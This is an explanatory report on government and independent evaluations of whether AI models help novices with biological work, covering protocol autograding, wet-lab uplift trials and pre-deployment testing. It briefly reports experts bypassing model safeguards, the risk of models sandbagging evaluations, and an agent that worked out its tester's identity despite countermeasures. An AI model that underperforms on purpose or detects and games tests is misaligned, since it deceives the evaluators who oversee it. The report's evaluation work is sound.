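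AI agents can do some of the computer work that comes before an experiment. The institute tested them on designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes. Agents became good at finding the necessary sequences in online databases but still struggled to join them in the right order. The institute estimated that agents might cut the design work from weeks to days. It did not describe a trial that timed people with and without an agent, so the estimate is best treated as expert opinion.

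### Writing a feasible protocol

A *protocol* is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. An expert needs several hours to write a detailed one, while a model produces one in seconds. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) explains how the institute scores protocols written by models.

The model receives a broad goal and has to write a complete protocol for reaching it. Specialists prepare a marking scheme from 0 to 10, in which each score requires everything that the lower scores require. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail even if skilled people carried it out. A score of 5 or more counts as *feasible*, and higher scores mean a better chance of success. Another language model, the *autograder*, checks the requirements from the lowest score upward until the protocol fails to meet one. It marks each protocol 10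 times, and the institute takes the median.

Pencharz and colleagues illustrated the method with the harmless task of making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants through pollen. The autograder rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then marked a small sample of the answers the autograder had passed and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common fault was using a generic piece of DNA to carry the new gene when the marking scheme required a specific one.

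The institute's usual sample is five protocols per task, so the 70% is a rough figure. The marking scheme may also have been too strict, and Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether naming the piece of DNA made success more likely. Still, a reader who saw only the 86% would have greatly overrated o1-preview.

By 2025 the institute was applying the method to bacteriology, virology and chemistry tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Models released in late 2024 were the first to write feasible protocols for these tasks, and AISI reported that models now outperformed PhD-level experts at writing them. It did not report how often human experts disagreed with the autograder on these more sensitive tasks.

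AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, which means recreating it from scratch. Some used frontier AI models and others used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

*Odds* are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not multiply the chance of success by 4.7. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely". That is roughly true only if hardly anyone succeeded without AI. If *p* is the chance of success without AI, the chance with it is

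4.7*p* / (1 − *p* + 4.7*p*).

The institute did not give *p*. The table shows what its result would mean for three possible values.

| Chance of success with internet only | Chance with AI | Range from the confidence interval | How many times likelier |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 |

AI makes a substantial difference in each case, even at the bottom of the range. This is the institute's strongest published evidence of uplift in biology, because it has both a comparison group and a measure of uncertainty.

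The institute gave no number of participants, but the confidence interval offers a clue. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

(ln 7.9 − ln 2.8) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.26.

Two equal groups would need at least about 130 people each to get an error that small if each person wrote one protocol, though there could have been fewer people if each wrote several. Either way, the study was probably much larger than the invented bacteria trial, which had 80 volunteers. It is less clear how the institute assigned people to the groups, or whether experts or an autograder marked their work.

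### What happened in the laboratory

The marking scheme estimates whether a protocol would work if someone followed it as written. But a beginner might contaminate the cells, misread an instrument or fail to notice that an early step had gone wrong. Pencharz and colleagues therefore doubted that written tasks could predict how well people would do in a laboratory, where recovering from a failed attempt is likely to be one of the hardest parts.

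To check whether the scores could be trusted, the institute tried "select" AI-written protocols in a wet lab and reported that they were feasible. It did not say how many it tried, how it chose them, or who did the work. If trained scientists did it, the result shows that the instructions were sound, but a novice might still have failed to follow them.

The institute's virus study found that AI helped non-experts write protocols that met a marking scheme. The institute did not report trying out the protocols, although Transformer wrote that it had tested that capability in a real laboratory. The study therefore does not show whether any of the non-experts could have recovered a virus.

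The institute has also tested novices in the laboratory, and it reported the results in two sentences. It found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an ...", and that those who consulted the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It did not publish the number of novices, the tasks, the success rate or the results of any group without a model. The claim that novices can succeed would be true even if only one in 20 did, and some might have managed with a search engine.

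The link between consulting the model and succeeding is also hard to interpret. The model's advice may have helped, but keen participants probably ask more questions and work more carefully, and someone whose experiment fails on the first day has less reason to keep asking. To separate these explanations, the institute would have to randomly assign some novices to work without the model.

Any estimate of risk depends heavily on the missing laboratory results. If a novice without AI has a 20% chance of writing a feasible protocol and a 10% chance of then carrying it out, the overall chance of success is 2%. A model that raises only the first probability, to 54%, brings the total to 5.4%. If it also doubles the chance of carrying out the protocol, the total is 10.8%. The virus study helps estimate the first probability but not the second, and laboratory trials by other organisations have found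 only modest gains.

By December 2024 the institute had run several uplift studies, according to Pencharz and colleagues. A year later it said it hoped to release more results from its laboratory work with novices, but its blog had listed no such study by late November 2026.

### Getting past the safeguards

The institute separately tests whether a model that could help a novice would refuse to do so. Its experts have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have examined. The institute reported that, for requests about biological misuse, this took them 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. It expected a novice to take far longer but did not report testing this.

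The roughly fortyfold increase comes from comparing only two models. The safeguards on other recent systems were still easy to bypass, and the institute found that more capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect because a company cannot fix faults in copies people have already downloaded.

These tests measure how often a model complies with a harmful request, but not whether its answer is correct or whether a novice could use it. The institute therefore also needs the biology results to judge the danger.

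### The people behind the tests

For a protocol task, the institute needs scientists to write the marking scheme and check the marks, engineers to build the autograder, and a laboratory to test some of the results. It does some of this work itself and buys the rest from outside suppliers.

The institute quickly built its own research staff. Between October 2023 and February 2024 it took on 23 researchers and recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to progress reports listed by AISI. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the team as one of the largest of its kind in the world. The December 2025 report lists more than 60 contributors but not their roles, so it is unclear how many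 are biologists or chemists.

The institute relied on outside scientists for the protocol tasks. Pencharz and colleagues thanked nine people from the consulting firm Deloitte in Britain and the United States for "critical contributions" to the tasks and marking schemes. Consultants let a small office cover specialities for which it could not justify permanent staff. But a few people then decide what counts as a feasible protocol, and the institute's staff said they would have preferred the consensus of a larger group.

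The work also has to be repeated for each new subject. Pencharz and colleagues needed several rounds of changes before the autograder's marks agreed well with those of experts, and they could reuse little of that work for a task in another field. An institute that lost its scientists could keep running its old tests but would struggle to write new ones when models became too capable for the old ones.

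The institute has other ways of bringing in expertise. Its 2024 agreement with the US centre provided for exchanges of experts, and later that year it offered bounties to outsiders for new tests of dangerous capabilities. It also pays other organisations to run whole trials. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes a study that the institute commissioned on how much AI helps less skilled attackers.

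The institute can also draw on what security officials know about real attackers. AISI has argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use this knowledge to assess national security risks. In biology, it could help evaluators choose tasks that resemble what real groups have tried to do.

### Biology work in 2026

The December 2025 results cover models released up to that October, and newer models have since done better on similar tests. In 2026 SecureBio, an American non-profit that tests models for biological risks, assessed an unreleased model that scored higher on its virology test than any other model it had examined. SecureBio's test uses different questions, so the result does not directly update the UK institute's scores, but it suggests that the 2025 scores understate how well the best models can now answer such questions.

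Most of the model tests the institute described on its blog in 2026 concerned cyber-attacks. By late November, AISI had listed two new biology studies, both dated 26 October. They examined specialised biological models and software, which scientists use for tasks such as predicting how a protein will behave.

One study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, such as the paper describing them. Some developers may want to limit a risky tool to approved scientists. If an agent can rebuild the tool from its description, that restriction will not stop a capable outsider for long, and developers would also have to think about how much detail to publish.

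The other study looked at *data filtering*, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This suits open-weight models because users cannot switch the safeguard off. The institute found that filtering worked on open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact. But the effect did not necessarily persist after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new data. Anyone with a copy of the model and suitable data can attempt this.

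Filtering the training data of open-weight language models had given a more encouraging result in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose researchers included institute staff. AISI reported that filtering could be over 10 times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than safeguards added after training, without significantly reducing performance. The protein study is a reason not to assume that the same protection will last in other kinds of model. Filtering also cannot stop users from finding the missing information elsewhere and pasting it into a conversation.

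### What outsiders cannot check

The institute publishes its results in aggregate and does not name the models or companies behind particular scores. It says it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, because a complete marking scheme for a dangerous experiment would show an attacker which steps matter most, and a model's best answer might serve as a set of instructions.

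Because the virology tasks are secret, outside scientists cannot repeat the tests or judge whether a "hard" laboratory task really was hard. The institute published the petunia task in detail because it was harmless, and readers learned that experts disagreed with most of the sampled marks. The virology tasks may or may not have similar problems.

AISI also warned that it might be underestimating the models, because it often could not fine-tune them and did not always give them as much computing power or as many tools as a determined user might. A model that recognised the test could also lower its score by sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. By December 2025 researchers had not seen a model do this without being told to. But in April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside its test environment had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

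The institute could publish more about its biology studies without helping anyone make a weapon. RAND reported that the cyber trial the institute commissioned was randomised and involved 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. If the institute published the same details for the biology studies, along with the success rate in each group, other scientists could work out whether a sizeable share of the novices using AI succeeded and whether a similar group did nearly as well without it.

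## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices

The UK institute's two sentences about novices in the laboratory did not give the number of participants, their tasks or the results of any comparison group. Two American teams have published all of these details. One team was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for NNSA, and the other was at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology. Both asked beginners to carry out real but harmless experiments, some with a chatbot and some without, and neither found a clear benefit from the chatbot. A third team ran a similar comparison with tasks done on computers and found that AI helped far more.

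### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five the internet with ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. The volunteers had to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task is routine for biologists and safe for beginners, but it requires some skills that an attacker might also need.

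The experiment took three days, and each stage depended on the one before. At the end, the researchers checked for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules. Anyone who failed could try once more, and an expert briefly helped people who were stuck.

Nine of the ten participants passed the first day on their first attempt. Three of the five people with ChatGPT then passed the second day, compared with one of the four remaining in the internet group. All four who passed went on to finish. After the second attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three in the internet group had completed every stage. Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin for only three of the four with ChatGPT and two of the three in the internet group.

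Chance could easily explain these differences. If ChatGPT had no effect, random assignment would put at least three of the four first-time finishers in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time, and most of the five people with confirmed proinsulin in that group half the time.

In an early version of the study, the researchers watched volunteers use a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak. The volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A test that marks only the written advice would probably miss both problems.

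The team also concluded that its task was too easy. If most people can finish without AI, there is little room for AI to help, so ideally hardly anyone in the comparison group should be able to complete the task. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested making tasks harder with time limits or mislabelled samples. They also recommended letting people try each stage even if they had failed the previous one, so that an early mistake does not hide what AI contributes later.

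They also argued that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They thought the studies should instead record in detail how AI changes what people do in the laboratory. A company could use such a record to decide which answers to restrict. But a government also wants to know whether a model makes success slightly or much more likely, and a study of ten people cannot establish that, however detailed it is.

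### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial for Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

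The trial had three core tasks, which represent the main stages of recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that cannot multiply on its own. They also did a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and a final task, measuring RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information.

The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

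The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The best models available at first included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last few weeks of the trial. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial mostly measured what they could do for beginners without those safeguards. Active Site published the success rates for each task, and Hong and colleagues reported the combined result for the three core tasks.

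| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three quarters or more than doubling them.

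The result depended heavily on a few participants. About 14 people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine without it. Only four of those 14 also assembled DNA, compared with five of the nine. If two more of the 14 had assembled DNA, more people would have completed both tasks with AI than without it.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that treats all five tasks as examples of the same kind of work and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes better use of the data.

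The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was also ahead at 21 of them. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, against 63% of those without. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers made several comparisons and did not adjust for the added risk of a false positive.

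Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a bottle without contaminating it. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### How many novices a trial needs

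Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. On those assumptions, 75 people per group would have been enough. The actual success rate was about 6%, and a trial with so few successes cannot detect a moderate effect.

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. Evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is

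n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435.

Here 0.075 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% would require only about 82 people per group, slightly more than Active Site had, and detecting a jump from 5% to 20% would require about 76. From a low starting point, the Active Site trial could therefore be expected to detect a fourfold increase but would usually miss a doubling. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

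A trial with two groups of 435 would need 870 people. Active Site's 153 participants filled the laboratory's morning and afternoon sessions for eight weeks, so the same laboratory would need six rounds, or 48 weeks without a break. Participants would spend about 136,000 hours in the laboratory, and staff would have to supervise them, replace the materials they used and test their samples.

The existing trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team over a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that took part in it. At the same cost per person, a trial with 870 people would cost nearly $11 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because the organisers would need to design the tasks only once. METR considers good staff harder to find than money. The team had to test the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 people. Future teams will also have to search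 hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice. Scientists who write good exam questions for chatbots may lack the skills to run a laboratory of beginners.

Companies also release models faster than anyone can run such trials. METR counted four new frontier models during Active Site's eight-week trial. If participants switch to each new model, the results reflect a mixture of models, but if they keep the old one, the results may apply to a product that few people still use. This problem would be much worse in a year-long trial.

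Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has shown that models now get close to full marks on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, so evaluators can no longer rely on low scores for reassurance. METR therefore proposes running a large human trial about every six months, with quick tests of each new model in between. Organisers can easily add another model to a trial once they have recruited participants, but splitting the same people into more groups leaves fewer in each.

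Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. Several organisations would share the cost of a large trial and identify the exact points at which AI helped. They would then turn those points into automated tests, for example by showing a new model the photograph that a confused participant took.

METR's plan depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial produces a worrying result. A company can do this when the model runs on its own computers, but not once it has released an open-weight model, so the evidence on an open-weight model has to be ready before release.

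### Novices working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer. The researchers came mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio. The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

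Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task.

Accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of the two accuracy rates.

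On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, however, and might have done better with more time.

The AI models alone often outperformed novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, while novices who could consult it scored 25%. Many participants evidently either failed to get the models' best answers or did not believe them.

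AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, which involved designing a virus experiment. Participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the key information, so AI had less to add. This suggests that much of AI's usual value lies in finding the right information. But the result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests.

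Zhang and colleagues were especially worried that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, and some questions may have been too ordinary to trigger a refusal. Still, the safeguards evidently did not stop novices from improving their scores on questions the researchers considered relevant to misuse.

### Why AI helped more on the screen

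The choice of model cannot explain much of the gap between the computer study and the Active Site trial, because participants in both used frontier models from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safeguards cannot explain it either. The laboratory participants gained less even though their models had no safety classifiers.

Chance is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 5% of answers are correct without AI, Zhang and colleagues' confidence interval means that AI multiplied accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.3. Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task was 0.74 to 2.62. The two ranges barely overlap, but they describe different kinds of task and the comparison is rough.

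Differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. Some people in the computer study had experience of testing language models, while the laboratory participants had a four-hour introduction. Forty per cent of the laboratory participants with AI never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of their cells might have got them better advice. But people in the computer study also often used AI badly and still gained a lot from it.

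The task and the outcome measure probably matter most. On a computer, a participant can copy a correct answer and get full marks without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn the answer into physical actions and notice when something has gone wrong, and one mistake can ruin several days' work. The main measure in the laboratory trial also required success at three difficult tasks, so someone who completed only two with AI's help still counted as a failure.

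This explanation fits the lack of tacit knowledge, but the AI models also gave participants bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis found that the models were frequently wrong, for example about which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Assembling DNA was also the only task at which the AI group did worse.

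If bad advice was the main obstacle for novices, the next generation of models could remove much of it, but a better chatbot would help only a little if the main obstacle was poor manual skill. The results for growing cells somewhat support the bad-advice explanation. Specialists had thought of growing cells as a skill people learn from a teacher at the bench, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without a teacher or a chatbot.

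The UK institute, AISI, found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7, close to Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio of 4.16. This result can be reconciled with Active Site's because it comes from a written task. All three studies fit the view that in 2025 AI greatly improved novices' written work but only modestly improved their laboratory work.

AISI's statement that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" would also be true of the Active Site trial, where 53 of the 77 people with AI grew human cells successfully, as did 42 of the 76 without it. AISI may have found a larger effect with other tasks, newer models or better-trained participants, but its published statement would be true even if it had not.

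The UK institute reported that people who consulted AI more were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success at growing cells. Their estimate was still positive (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), and the apparent disagreement may be due only to chance.

### How far the trials bear on real attacks

Sceptics can point out that the Active Site trial spared its participants several difficulties that a real attacker would face. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to work in secret. The organisers supplied the materials and switched off the safety classifiers. The virus was simpler to produce than influenza, and participants could do the tasks separately rather than as a single project. Even so, about 94% of them failed to complete the core tasks.

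The result also contradicted many experts' predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity specialists, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. People who know how to do laboratory work may forget how hard it is for a beginner, which is a good reason for governments not to rely on expert opinion alone.

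The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, gives a different reason for scepticism about AI that designs new viruses. When researchers built 285 AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, only 16 worked, even though the researchers had more than 14,000 related genomes to train on. Wain-Hobson thinks there would be far less data for traits such as spreading between people. Predicting a virus's behaviour from its genes is also hard. His argument is strong for new diseases, but a novice who copies a known virus does not have to predict its behaviour.

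Some people think the trials understate the risk because participants had 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, while an attacker might keep trying for a year. Attackers could also work in a group, and the most dangerous person is unlikely to be an average undergraduate. METR argues that trials should also test whether AI helps teams of experts, who need less help. Such trials would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

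The success rate, though low, is also a cause for concern. Nine of the 153 beginners completed all three core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not count on inexperience to prevent them. If they are right, the risk that novices pose without AI deserves as much attention as the risk AI adds.

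Machines may eventually do some of the work that the novices failed to do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed its breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. Turner notes that it does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous. But a trial in which people do all the work by hand would not measure how much such a laboratory could help.

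The evidence so far supports the sceptics' view that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists within two months. That finding does not necessarily apply to later models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice on the problems the earlier ones had failed to solve, including the choice of DNA pieces. This removes one known obstacle, but a novice still has to follow the advice successfully.

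By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are right about 2026, the effect will be too small for any practical trial to detect, because detecting even a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 people per group.

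A repeat of the trial could still detect a much larger effect. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Detecting a difference that large takes about 50 people per group, so a trial of the original size would very likely find it.

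Britain may soon be able to run such trials regularly. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's job is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The public money alone would pay for dozens of trials as expensive as Active Site's, but the lab would also need to find people to run them.

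## The US centre's tests of unreleased and foreign models

The US centre tests American models before their release under voluntary agreements, and it downloads and tests Chinese open-weight models once they are public. A company may finish a new model only weeks before selling it, so the centre works to that timetable, which is too short for laboratory trials with novices that take months. By its own count, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it has published biology results for only a few models and apparently no nuclear results.

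### What the agreements give evaluators

The US centre, CAISI, signed its first two testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), though the announcement later disappeared from its website. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan.

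The agreements cover tests before release, further tests afterwards and joint research. Companies often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of several American models with their outer safeguards switched off. The models could still refuse requests as the companies had trained them to, and some of these refusals may have lowered the scores.

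The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations, so another agency would presumably have to lead a test that used nuclear secrets. The centre's part would be to get the company to hand over the model.

### The biology tests of late 2024

The fullest public example of a US pre-deployment evaluation dates from late 2024, when the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the model's release on 22 October and published a technical report four weeks after it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both institutes tested the model's biological capabilities, but the UK institute withheld its biology results.

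The US evaluators used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. Some questions involve interpreting a table from a scientific paper, and others involve working with DNA or protein sequences. The evaluators chose it over a test of textbook knowledge because models already did about as well as experts on that kind of test. LAB-Bench also came with scores from biologists with doctorates.

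The evaluators first tried their methods on a separate set of tasks, checked the results for faults in their set-up and adjusted the prompts before running the full test. Claude on its own scored well below the experts in every category except reading tables. With access to software that biologists use, it beat the experts on the DNA and protein questions. An evaluator who had tested Claude only without that software would have concluded that experts were still well ahead.

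The evaluators also compared Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, all of which were already available to the public. Without the extra software, Claude did about as well as these models. The comparison is useful to a government because releasing a model that is no better than existing ones adds little danger, though it does not show whether the existing models were already dangerous.

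US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that they had little time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so real users would probably get more out of the model. Their error bars showed one standard error, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. They also warned against reading the results as a sign that Claude was safe to release.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December, 13 days after the model's release. o1 did about as well as the best earlier models on biology questions, and extra software again improved its scores. The tested version had trouble using tools, so the evaluators added simple ways for it to recover from mistakes. A better-tuned version might have scored higher. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its report on o1 but left out the results.

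Neither exercise included human novices or tested the models on chemistry or nuclear topics. The biology questions came from ordinary research, where vaccine developers and attackers use the same skills. They were stand-ins for misuse tasks, and nobody connected the scores to a particular attacker or obstacle.

NIST's list of the centre's publications up to June 2026 contains no obvious successor to these two reports. A successor would need harder questions, because Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such tests no longer reveal anything about new models. They also found that models had recently improved most on the difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

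### Who supplies the weapons knowledge

The US centre relies on other agencies for much of its knowledge of weapons. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. US AISI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency
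- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its remit covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security as well as cyber-attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

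The source of biological expertise is fairly clear, since specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests of o1. The Energy Department is the obvious source of nuclear expertise, but US AISI did not say which of the department's offices or scientists would help, and it did not name NNSA. NNSA had already been testing Claude for seven months when the taskforce began.

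The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the ten, did name its two representatives, an applied research psychologist who led work on AI literacy and a colleague who ran the laboratory's investment in generative AI. PNNL (2024) presented the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment. Both representatives worked on AI rather than weapons, though they could presumably consult colleagues who knew more about nuclear matters. A long list of member agencies therefore doesn't show how much time weapons scientists spend on a model.

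In an ordinary evaluation, the company gives its model to the US centre. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and they regularly send comments through the taskforce. In the 2024 exercises, the centre shared the findings with the company before the model's release. Sharing findings is straightforward for a public biology test, but a nuclear test may produce findings that the company is not cleared to read. The taskforce may have a way to share such findings, as NNSA did with its list of indicators for Anthropic, but neither the centre nor its partners have described one.

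### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer. It downloads the model and runs it on its own cloud servers, so the developer does not see the questions. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. It published two further assessments of Chinese models in 2026.

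By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The centre had chosen its tests in advance and included two whose questions were not public, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report. The disagreement supports independent testing, because a government that relied on the company's figures would have misjudged the model by about half a year.

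The assessment covered biology and chemistry only as academic subjects. One test, FrontierScience, contains difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, some from international student olympiads. The other, GPQA-Diamond, is a graduate-level multiple-choice test. Neither measures how much a model could help someone with a weapon, and the centre did not test whether DeepSeek V4 Pro refused dangerous requests.

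| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| Translating software between languages | 78% | 44% |

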